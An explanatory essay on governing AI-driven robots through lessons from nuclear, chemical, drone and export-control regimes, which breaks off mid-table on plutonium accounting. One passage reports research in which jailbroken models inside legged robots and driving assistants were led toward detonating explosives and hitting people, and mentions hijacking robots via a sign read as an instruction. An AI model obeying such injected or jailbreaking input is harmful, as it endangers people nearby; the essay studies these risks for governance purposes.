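# What nuclear, chemical, drone and machine-tool controls teach about governing AI-driven robots

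## What is being governed when a general AI system is given a body?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid robot, a four-legged walker, a drone, a driverless car or a fixed factory arm. In *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) count a system as embodied AI if it makes many decisions by itself, copes with changing surroundings and can do diverse tasks. The machine's shape is a poor guide to whether it qualifies. They give the example of a humanoid that sits at a reception desk and waves at visitors, which looks human but has one narrow job. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy, which is a problem for lawmakers, who have to specify which machines a statute covers. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a policy analysis with the same main title, describe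 the term as partly a marketing device for setting recent products apart from ordinary robotics.

A robot's effector is the part that acts on the world, such as an arm, gripper, leg, rotor or sprayer. A chatbot has no effector, so its output can cause injury only if a person or another device acts on it.

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, more broadly, both beneficial and harmful ones. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, serves many tasks across the whole economy. A rocket motor for launching satellites is dual-use but not general-purpose. A robot with a general AI model on board could be both. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found that Chinese government researchers had proposed embodied AI for production lines and the care of old people, while PLA Daily, the Chinese army's newspaper, had envisaged machines that observe, decide and act on the battlefield.

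### Inside a legged robot

Spot, a four-legged robot from the American firm Boston Dynamics, walks around industrial sites looking for faults. Robots of this kind consist of layers supplied by different companies, often in different countries.

The body is the frame, battery, legs and joints. Each joint needs an actuator, a unit that combines a motor, gears and a controller. *지난해 4족보행 로봇 시장, 중국이 90% 이상 장악* (Kwon, 2026) puts actuators at more than 60 percent of a robot's production cost. The body also holds a computer. Most leading Chinese makers work with the American chip firm Nvidia, whose Jetson modules go directly into the robot. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study by MERICS, a German institute that follows China, notes that US export controls have not so far focused on such chips.

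The AI model runs on the computer. The newest type, the vision-language-action model, generates movement much as a chatbot generates text. It takes in camera images and an instruction, both split into small units called tokens, and predicts which tokens come next. Software then turns the predicted tokens into motor commands.

The model depends on its training data. Chatbots could learn from an enormous stock of written text, but no comparable stock exists for touch, grip and balance. According to MERICS, the Shanghai maker AgiBot has built facilities where robots work through different scenarios just to generate data, while its rival Unitree trains its machines in simulation. Data from one robot is also hard to reuse on another, because makers have standardised neither hardware nor software.

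A network link connects the robot to its operator. Boston Dynamics (2023) advertises software called Orbit for running a fleet "from six feet or six hundred miles away". Finally, the payload is whatever the robot carries for the job, such as a thermal camera, a gripper or, in principle, a gun.

Boston Dynamics' Spot shows how software can change what a robot does while its body stays the same. After an update in January 2026, a patrolling Spot that detects a person can stop, switch on its lights, take ordinary and thermal pictures, send an alert and walk on without an operator, according to Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update*. A robot that a factory bought to inspect pumps could now also guard the site. A customs officer who measured it before and after the update would probably have found the same weight, speed and leg strength. In April, Boston Dynamics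 connected Spot to Gemini Robotics, a Google model, which let it read industrial gauges (Automation World, *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot*, 2026).

Swapping the payload has a similar effect. Boston Dynamics says Spot can detect early signs of trouble in moving parts with an acoustic imager, and survey the building it walks through with a laser scanner. The company's *Media Coverage* page mentions pilot projects with explosive ordnance as well as the robot's regular work in hundreds of factories and foundries. The company has also opened an interface to Spot's individual joints, so outside researchers can teach the robot movements the company never programmed.

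This makes "the robot" a poor unit for regulation. Its body can be shipped across a border separately from its model, which can be sent as a file. The robot's abilities may also change within months of an official approving it.

### Where the harm comes from

An owner can deliberately misuse a robot by strapping a weapon to it or, more subtly, by jailbreaking its AI model with a prompt that bypasses the model's safety training. Perlo and colleagues cite experiments in which commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants had inherited the vulnerability to jailbreaks of the language models inside them. The physical tasks in question included detonating explosives and deliberately colliding with people.

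An outsider can also seize a robot whose owner is innocent. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) worry most that a capable attacker will find one flaw common to many machines and take control of them all at once, so that a country's robots are "one software update or hack away" from serving an adversary. In their hypothetical attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, drones and ground robots carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks while hijacked vehicles block the roads to fire engines. Nothing like this has happened. The scenario also relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, and the RAND team acknowledge that experts do not agree on when that might arrive. Their more modest argument, that general robots carry more risk than specialised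 ones with the same flaw, holds up without AGI, because a hijacked humanoid can do much more than a hijacked vacuum cleaner.

Robots can also cause harm that nobody ordered. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict what will happen, and a swarm of robots that runs people over while trying to free itself from a jam. One cause is what roboticists call the reality gap, in which a model trained in simulation encounters floors, lighting and people that the simulation left out. Badly specified goals and broken parts can also cause such harm. Robots have already gone out of control at shows and public events, though without serious injuries so far, according to Alwakeel News' *أكثر من 400 روبوت بشري.. الصين تعزز ريادتها في التكنولوجيا*.

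These cases need different remedies. Checking the buyer's identity doesn't stop a hijacker, because the buyer was honest. Strong encryption keeps a hijacker out but doesn't stop a malicious owner, who holds the keys. Neither measure helps in the milk case. Some attacks don't fit neatly into one case. For example, a stranger who holds up a sign that the robot reads as an instruction briefly takes control of it without breaking into anything.

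The more an embodied AI system can do, the more ways there tend to be to attack it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 500 papers, arranges these systems by their capabilities. A face-recognition door lock only perceives, so an attacker can only fool its sensor. A museum guide robot also reasons and talks, a driverless car also plans a route, and a humanoid also handles objects. With each added capability, an early error can also affect more of what the system does. A small disturbance in a car's camera image can make the car misidentify a stop sign, and its planning software then uses that mistake as input.

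### A wider map of the risks

Injury is only part of what worries people about robots. Perlo and colleagues sort the risks into four classes:

- Physical risks are deliberate and accidental harm.
- Informational risks are invasion of privacy and misinformation. A robot with cameras and microphones follows people into rooms where no fixed camera hangs, and it can repeat a language model's errors to somebody who trusts it.
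- Economic risks are lost jobs, wider inequality between those who own robots and those who rent them, and the concentration of power in firms or governments that no longer depend on human labour.
- Social risks include discrimination, muddle over who is liable, opaque decisions, unhealthy attachment to machines and, at the far end, a society that has reorganised itself around them.

They then checked this list against policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, looking at three neighbouring technologies: classic robots, autonomous vehicles and purely digital AI agents. In all three, they found a serious lack of rules on economic risks, emotional attachment and the transformation of society. Physical safety had the most existing policy to build on. Their review leaves out military robots and China, which are large omissions for arms control, and they say both deserve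 separate attention.

### How many machines, and what they can do

Counts of humanoid robots sometimes differ widely. MERICS estimates that China made 12,800 in 2025, about 90 percent of the world total. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's statistical body, counted about 7,000 sold worldwide that year. Its tally covers industrial and professional use and excludes consumer and military machines, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

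The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted roughly 19,100 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, with Chinese makers accounting for more than 97 percent, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Another research firm, Counterpoint, put the total at 22,000, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that a third firm, IDC, attributes more than 19,000 to China alone but puts that at just 77.9 percent of the world total, which implies a total above 24,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry committee claims more than 40,000 from China in the same six months.

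The estimates differ partly because definitions of "humanoid" differ. AgiBot's sales include robots with a human torso on wheels, and Unitree, which mostly sells walking ones, has complained for months that the wheeled robots are not humanoids. The committee's number is still about double anyone else's and should probably carry less weight until somebody reconciles it with the rest. Twenty to twenty-five thousand humanoids in half a year is a fair working figure.

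That is a small population by the standards of robotics. IFR (2026) reports 5 million industrial robots working in factories worldwide, with more than 600,000 installed in 2025, and almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped that year. Most of the factory robots are fixed arms that repeat one job. Four-legged robots are more widely deployed than humanoids, so a rule on legged robots would for now apply mainly to them. Kwon, citing Counterpoint, reports that 46,000 shipped in 2025, over 90 percent of them Chinese, and nearly 35,000 in the first half of 2026. About 14,000 of those went to industrial work such as plant inspection, security patrols and fire response.

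In Counterpoint's breakdown, 33.6 percent of humanoid robots went into entertainment, 27 percent into research and the production of training data, 19 percent into guiding visitors, 12.8 percent into manufacturing and 4.9 percent into logistics. Smart Analytics Global's figure of over 70 percent for "industrial and commercial applications" sounds far more upbeat. But Counterpoint's categories other than research and data also add up to about 70 percent, so the two firms may well be describing the same machines, with Smart Analytics Global counting entertainment and guide robots as commercial.

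Humanoid robots have modest abilities in real work. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, rates humanoids in Chinese factories at half the efficiency of a person, according to MERICS. They carry loads of up to 30 kilograms, sort parts, do simple assembly and check quality. They struggle to thread cables, insert small parts or coordinate a job with many steps. The robots in videos of dancing and kickboxing are mostly following a program or a remote operator. Carmakers are among the keenest early customers, but the IFR's secretary general told Reuters that they have only single or double digits of humanoids per plant. Price also limits adoption. A Chinese industrial humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average, and one brokerage that MERICS cites puts the break-even point at 160,000. Software and prices can both change quickly, though, and robots already in use can receive a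 new AI model.

### The tools that governments have

The rules, institutions and practices by which states govern one technology make up a regime. Most regimes combine several tools.

Treaties bind the states that join them, but there is little treaty law on robots yet. When Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025, the main step at the United Nations was a resolution opening talks on lethal autonomous weapons. A treaty usually needs verification, which means using inspections, measurements or records to check that parties keep their commitments. Vermeer and colleagues doubt that inspections could keep up with the number of robots they expect.

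Other controls apply at the border. An export control list names the goods, software and know-how that may leave a country only with a licence. An end-use control extends the licence requirement to unlisted items because of who will use them or for what purpose. Import bans restrict what may enter a country. El Balad's *الصين تهيمن على سوق الروبوتات البشرية عالمياً بحصة تتجاوز 97 بالمائة* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the United States barred new Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots, along with some components, in late July 2026.

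Within a country, product certification requires a manufacturer to prove that a machine is safe before selling it. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires safety tests by outside assessors and prohibits a machine from acting beyond its "defined task and movement space". That limit is sensible for a welding arm but much harder to apply to a robot marketed for its ability to do tasks that nobody defined in advance. Perlo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locking mechanisms to evaluate such a robot.

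Liability rules decide who pays after damage occurs. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, is responsible in place of the driver while the car drives itself. German law instead holds the "keeper" of a highly automated car strictly liable. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the manufacturer and whoever wrote the last software update.

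Rules on use restrict what people do with a machine rather than the machine itself. For example, the EU requires a remote pilot to take responsibility for every drone flight. Vermeer and colleagues suggest keeping weapons off civilian robots, barring robots from zones around refineries, and allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station. They acknowledge that customers buy robots for the same strength and dexterity that would make a hijacked one dangerous, and that a manufacturer can comply with the letter of a ban while designing around its purpose.

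People look to past regimes because governments have already tried most of these tools on technologies that were also too useful to ban, and the results can be studied. Vermeer and colleagues point to aviation and financial regulation as models, though they call them imperfect. People disagree about whether nuclear technology, the most famous precedent, resembles AI at all.

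## What makes a dual-use technology controllable?

Almost everything is dual-use to some degree, so the same controls won't necessarily work on nuclear technology and AI just because both are dual-use. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), point out that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian value, so a civilian use alone cannot prevent agreement. They use two properties of a technology, distinguishability and integration, to try to explain why states managed to limit missiles and warships but not anti-satellite weapons.

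### Catching cheats without giving away secrets

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, while many lethal microbes also have peaceful uses and are too small to see.
- Development pathway: if the same equipment and methods produce both versions, a state can work towards the military one while claiming to build the civilian one.
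- Deployment pattern: in the 1970s, nuclear missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges, while space rockets stood on large launch sites above ground.
- Conversion speed: the longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the longer other states have to notice.

Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a country's military and civilian life. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its cost, since cheaper technologies spread further. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. Armies use artillery widely, but it has hardly any civilian use beyond avalanche control. Only a few specialised military units handle chemical weapons, but the industry behind those weapons serves the whole economy.

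Distinguishability and integration matter because an arms control agreement has to reveal enough information to detect cheating without exposing unrelated secrets. Inspectors need more information when a technology's distinguishability is low, and giving them that information is more dangerous when its integration is high.

Suppose two rivals agree to ban armed drones and keep civilian ones. One factory could make both, so inspectors would have to go inside to check compliance. They would also learn how the host could produce other military drones, which would help in choosing targets for bombing or sabotage, and they might pick up trade secrets about commercial power systems. The host could therefore have good reason to keep inspectors out even if it had no intention of cheating.

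### Four combinations

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves. They split some into periods, which gave 29 episodes.

A technology should be easiest to control when its military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart and it has few uses. Long-range rockets came to meet both conditions. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile numbers. American satellites could already find the Soviet launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so Washington asked for extensive inspections. Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger while missiles had moved into hardened silos. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the SALT agreements of that decade limited long-range missiles. Other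 scholars credit better satellites for the agreements. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate pointed to the growing differences between missiles and space rockets.

If a technology has few uses but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, states need intrusive inspections and can usually accept them. Nuclear technology is the main example. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but an inspector inside it learns little about the host's tanks or ships. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets. They raised no wider military risk, and they saw some advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

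States can often verify compliance from a distance when a technology is widely used but its military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without inspections, because intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. Where states did need inspections, they restricted them. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended inspections after a set period.

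Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination, hard to distinguish and widely used, the "dead zone". The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. One difficulty was that a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems. Yet the same two governments signed a missile agreement in 1979 and another, with highly intrusive inspections, in 1987. This contrast is probably the best evidence for the theory, since hostility between the superpowers cannot easily explain why the missile talks succeeded and the anti-satellite talks failed.

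Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because they assigned the scores themselves and only five episodes fall in the dead zone. They also give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same scores (hard to distinguish, little military integration, high civilian integration) but put only the biological weapons in the dead zone. The theory should explain why the chemical treaty has intrusive inspections and the biological treaty has none, but identical scores cannot account for that difference, so some other factor must.

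Technologies can also move between the groups. Rockets became easier to control as their military and civilian versions diverged. Drones became harder to control after 2006, as cheap commercial models spread and came to resemble military ones.

### Suppliers, traces and stakes

The number of suppliers and owners also affects how easily a technology can be controlled. In *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of the American Academy's *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016), Harris ranks nuclear technology as the easiest of three to govern, followed by biology and then information technology. When she wrote, 15 countries had plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. Fewer than ten countries supplied that technology and reactors. In biology, a group of exporting countries controlled more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories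 of equipment, which laboratories of every kind used. Cyber weapons needed no special material, and about 15 billion devices were already on the internet.

Harris argues that the development of cyber weapons is nearly impossible to govern because it has no chokepoint. A chokepoint is a necessary, scarce input made by few suppliers, so controlling it controls the technology. She also considers whether forbidden work leaves a trace. Work with nuclear material does, but work on the other parts of a bomb leaves no obvious trace.

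Governments must also care enough about the harm to restrict themselves. According to Harris, human lives have mattered most so far. Cyberattacks had shut down Estonian banking services, destroyed Iranian centrifuges and exposed the records of tens of millions of shoppers, but governments had made no concerted effort to control such attacks, perhaps because nobody had died. Countries without a technology may also see controls as an excuse to keep it from them, and may want something in return for agreeing.

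The American political scientist Jonathan Tucker came closest to a scoring system in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book he edited on new biological and chemical technologies. He separated the risk of misuse from governability, meaning how well a technology lends itself to rules. Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, lists the criteria. Risk depends on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm could result and how soon. Governability has five criteria:

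- embodiment, or whether the technology consists mainly of hardware or of intangible information
- maturity
- convergence, or how many scientific disciplines it combines
- rate of advance
- international diffusion

Each gets a rating of high, medium or low. Mature hardware that changes slowly and exists in few countries is presumably the easiest to control. Many newer technologies don't fit that description. *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2023), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes them as largely intangible, with private companies driving innovation. It concludes that only some of the older controls would suit them and that others would do more harm than good.

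Embodiment is hard to score when a technology is both physical and informational. Sprinkle (2013), reviewing the book *Innovation, Dual use, and Security*, mentions a contributor's objection that DNA is both tangible and a store of information. A robot is similarly hard to score because it combines a metal body with an AI model that its owner can download.

Of the 14 current technologies in Tucker's book, only chemical microprocess devices, which are miniature reactors that make chemicals in tiny channels, rated high on both risk and governability. Sprinkle warns that they could produce a chemical weapon in a very small space without remote sensors detecting it. So a technology can rate high on governability and still be very hard for treaty inspectors to monitor. Tucker's idea of governance included domestic regulation, professional guidelines and codes of conduct as well as treaties.

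Moodie doubts that another equally expert team would have given all the same scores. He also complains that the book offers little help in choosing rules after the scoring. He points out that experts know least about a technology's risks early on, when rules could have the greatest effect, and this applies to robots as well.

### After the signing

An agreement can still fail after states have signed it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, looked for lessons for AI in five international arrangements, comparing the purpose, powers and governance structure of each and how it dealt with suspected violations. The five were:

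- the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities
- the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals
- the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries voluntarily coordinate export control lists for arms and dual-use goods
- the Biological Weapons Convention

The main lesson Wasil and colleagues draw is the importance of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with over 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991, the extent of which became known abroad only through defectors. The IAEA and OPCW can send inspectors, which Wasil and colleagues consider crucial to their effectiveness. Still, it was an Iranian opposition group that exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors confirmed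 violations only afterwards. Inspections seem to have worked better for confirming suspected violations than for detecting them in the first place.

In 2001, the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Wasil and colleagues report two objections to the plan. Inspections might expose proprietary information, and a cheat could still hide work in undeclared facilities. Harris adds that the American biotechnology and drug industries opposed on-site inspections. The plan apparently fell in the dead zone, where inspections reveal too much sensitive information but still miss too many violations.

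Decision rules can also cause trouble. Wassenaar decides everything by consensus, so Russia has been able to block updates to the control lists, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and elects the rest with geography taken into account. Both the IAEA and the OPCW reward members by helping them use nuclear energy or chemistry peacefully. Neither can punish a serious violator directly, so they refer such cases to the UN Security Council. Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and Russian vetoes protected it in the Security Council.

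Wasil and colleagues compared only existing arrangements, so they can't show why states never reached agreement on other technologies. Vaynman and Volpe, who include failed negotiations and technologies that nobody tried to limit, offer better evidence on that question.

### Uranium and a warehouse robot

Six conditions emerge from this work. The table applies them to enriched uranium and to a legged robot that uses a general AI model to move boxes around a warehouse. The ratings are rough judgements, and the nuclear ones rely on Harris and on Vaynman and Volpe.

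| Condition | Enriched uranium | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable use: outsiders can tell harmful from peaceful use | Weak. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. | Weak. The same body can carry boxes or a weapon, and a new payload or AI model changes its job quickly. |
| Limited integration: the technology has few uses, away from other activities | Strong. It serves energy, research and nuclear weapons, mostly at isolated sites. | Medium and falling. Few warehouses use such robots yet, but makers are selling them for many kinds of work. |
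| Chokepoint: one scarce input decides who can have it | Strong. Few countries supply enrichment technology. | Medium. Chinese firms dominate production and many use American computers, but a determined maker could probably find substitutes. |
| Detectable activity: forbidden work leaves signs | Strong for nuclear material, weak for a bomb's other parts. | Weak. A factory is visible, but a software change inside a robot isn't. |
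| Few holders: a small number of parties have it | Strong. Fifteen countries had enrichment or reprocessing plants in 2016. | Weak. There are few large makers, but almost any business can be a customer. |
| Agreement on the harm: states fear the same outcome | Strong. The danger has been clear since Hiroshima. | Weak so far. Governments worry variously about jobs, spying, accidents and war. |

Detectable activity and distinguishable use are separate conditions, and uranium meets only the first. An American official explained in 1967 that other countries could often locate a nuclear facility on their own but usually couldn't tell what went on inside without an inspection.

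The ratings shouldn't be added up, because a strong rating on one condition can make up for a weak one on another. Uranium's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, but it has so few uses that states can tolerate inspectors, who check how it is used with the help of records of the material. The robot has no such advantage. To confirm that it had no hidden military function, an inspector would need access to its AI model, which the maker might also use in other products. The visit could also reveal the warehouse's stock and customers. Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse this kind of access to AI systems, for fear of exposing other weapons or commercial products.

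The robot's rating for chokepoints is the most debatable. Beijing could restrict the supply by itself. Other governments could do much less without its cooperation, although Washington has some leverage through the computers. Because there are few makers, rules for makers would probably be easier to enforce than rules for owners.

Governments' agreement on the harm could change fastest. Harris observes that cyber weapons endanger lives only indirectly. A robot with a strong enough arm can kill someone directly, so a serious attack or accident might persuade governments of the danger much sooner than years of data breaches did.

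Vaynman and Volpe excluded means of production and anything that can't serve as a weapon or carry one, so their data don't cover warehouse robots, though an armed robot would qualify. The nearest technologies they scored are motor vehicles and drones since 2006, both of which fall in the dead zone. For AI, they suggest that states focus on limiting behaviour rather than capabilities, since outsiders can observe what a system does without seeing how it works. The drawback is that a state can respond only after the damage is done.

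### What the theories leave out

Accidents get little attention. In her *Introduction* to the American Academy volume, Harris notes that some definitions of dual-use research cover unintended harm as well as deliberate misuse. But Tucker scores technologies on the assumption that someone intends harm, and Sprinkle says the book hardly discusses biosafety. A robot that drops a crate on a worker needs better testing, regardless of its distinguishability score.

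The theories also apply better to states than to anonymous attackers. Rosner writes in his *Preface* to the same volume that effective governance presumes an ability to identify and punish violators. Investigators can sometimes trace nuclear material to its origin, but finding the source of a cyberattack may be practically impossible. A hijacked robot would fall between these cases, since police could recover the machine and find its owner without learning who hijacked it.

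The dead zone also doesn't rule out domestic law. Vaynman and Volpe found no arms control agreements on motor vehicles, but governments license drivers, set safety standards and decide who pays after a crash. A carmaker may dislike showing its designs to a national regulator, but doing so doesn't reveal them to a foreign army.

Some of the conditions that make a technology controllable are partly results of control. Few countries can enrich uranium, partly because supplier countries have refused for decades to export the technology. Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets partly because governments put them in silos. A new technology scored before anyone has tried to control it will therefore probably look harder to control than it is. Governments could create some of these conditions for robots, for instance by requiring civilian models to have features that are slow and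 costly to remove.

The largest factor Vaynman and Volpe leave out is political will. They do so deliberately, to isolate the effect of technology, and they accept that the balance of power and domestic politics also affect agreements. Long-range missiles are in their most favourable group for agreements, and the New START treaty of 2011 gave the United States and Russia regular inspections of each other's forces. Russia halted those inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine, even though missiles hadn't become any harder to inspect.

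The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had extensive monitoring too. The United States withdrew in 2018, objecting, among other things, that the deal didn't restrict Iran's ballistic missiles. IAEA reports showed that Iran kept to the terms for a time afterward, but Iran began to abandon them as the United States tightened sanctions.

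## How did nuclear controls work, and does a robot have anything like fissile material?

Governments first tried to protect the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, with little success. They then built controls around fissile material, meaning forms of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because every nuclear weapon needs it and inspectors can measure it.

### Why control settled on material

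On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of how it had built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb programme, supported publication because he wanted to justify the programme's cost and set limits on what people could safely discuss in public. He also believed, wrongly, that the account would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police had it translated and had 30,000 copies printed, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the first attempts to govern nuclear technology. The British scientist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets further secrets. Two senior American science officials had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

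Groves had also hoped that a shortage of ore would hold the Soviet Union back. The United States was secretly trying to monopolise the world's high-grade uranium, and Groves believed, again wrongly, that Moscow couldn't exploit its poorer deposits quickly without a "revolution in extraction techniques".

The harder steps in making bomb material come after mining. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb, and enriching it takes a specialised plant. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a reactor has to create it and a reprocessing plant has to extract it. Reprocessing began in the wartime bomb programme and found civilian uses only later, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Modern controls concentrate on these later steps. Under the standard agreement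 with the IAEA, full inspection procedures begin once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, and don't apply to mining or ore processing.

### The plans of 1946

In early 1946, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. The group assumed that inspections alone wouldn't be enough, so it proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own all the raw material and carry out every dangerous activity itself. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the experts mistakenly thought nobody could use in a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

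This plan avoided the need to tell peaceful enrichment from military enrichment. Only the Authority would be allowed to enrich uranium, so any other enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as US representative, presented a tougher version to the UN that June. He told delegates that they had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch left mining and refining to private companies and insisted on swift punishment for violators, which no Security Council veto could block. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would keep their bombs until much later. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress.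 Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to proceed.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. The United States would not accept this. When Baruch's plan came to a vote in December, ten countries supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

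Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several obstacles would have made the talks fail. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought the bomb made up for their smaller army in Europe, and they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet facilities to attack. The public quarrel over the veto mattered little, since the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty was war. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have changed the result, though they caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

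The number of American and Soviet warheads rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. But the idea of international oversight survived, and Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers the Baruch Plan relevant because of its legacy in nuclear safeguards.

### The treaty's bargain

Safeguards are the IAEA's measures to detect diversion of nuclear material from peaceful use. They became part of a wider bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

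This was much less ambitious than the plans of 1946, because countries could keep their own plants. It also suited both superpowers. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. By the time of the NPT, they argue, each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

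The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but their scope varied. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept them only on particular items, and the five nuclear-weapon states accept them at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### How to look for missing plutonium

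Safeguards rest on material accounting, which resembles a stocktake. The plant's operator does the measuring, and inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own. For each part of a plant, the calculation needs four quantities:

- PB, the stock at the beginning of the period
- X, everything added during the period
- Y, everything removed, including shipments and measured waste
- PE, the stock that the operator finds at the end

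The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is the difference between what the records say should be there and what the operator finds:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Suppose a plant starts with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. According to its records, it should have 400 kilograms left. If the operator finds only 370, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kilograms.

Whether that is alarming depends on the kind of plant. Where the material stays in separate, countable items such as fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero. In a plant that handles powders and liquids, it almost never is, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment. The MUF can even be negative, when the plant seems to have gained plutonium.

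The IAEA compares the missing amount with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. The values allow for losses during manufacture. Inspectors also consider how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

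The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent (one standard deviation) for reprocessing plants. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the plant would appear to have lost or gained more than 80 kilograms in about one year out of three, even if nobody had diverted any plutonium.

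Inspectors therefore need a threshold for raising an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 percent of years without theft, the threshold is about 132 kilograms. The table shows how likely they would be to detect a theft using only the accounts.

| Plutonium stolen in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
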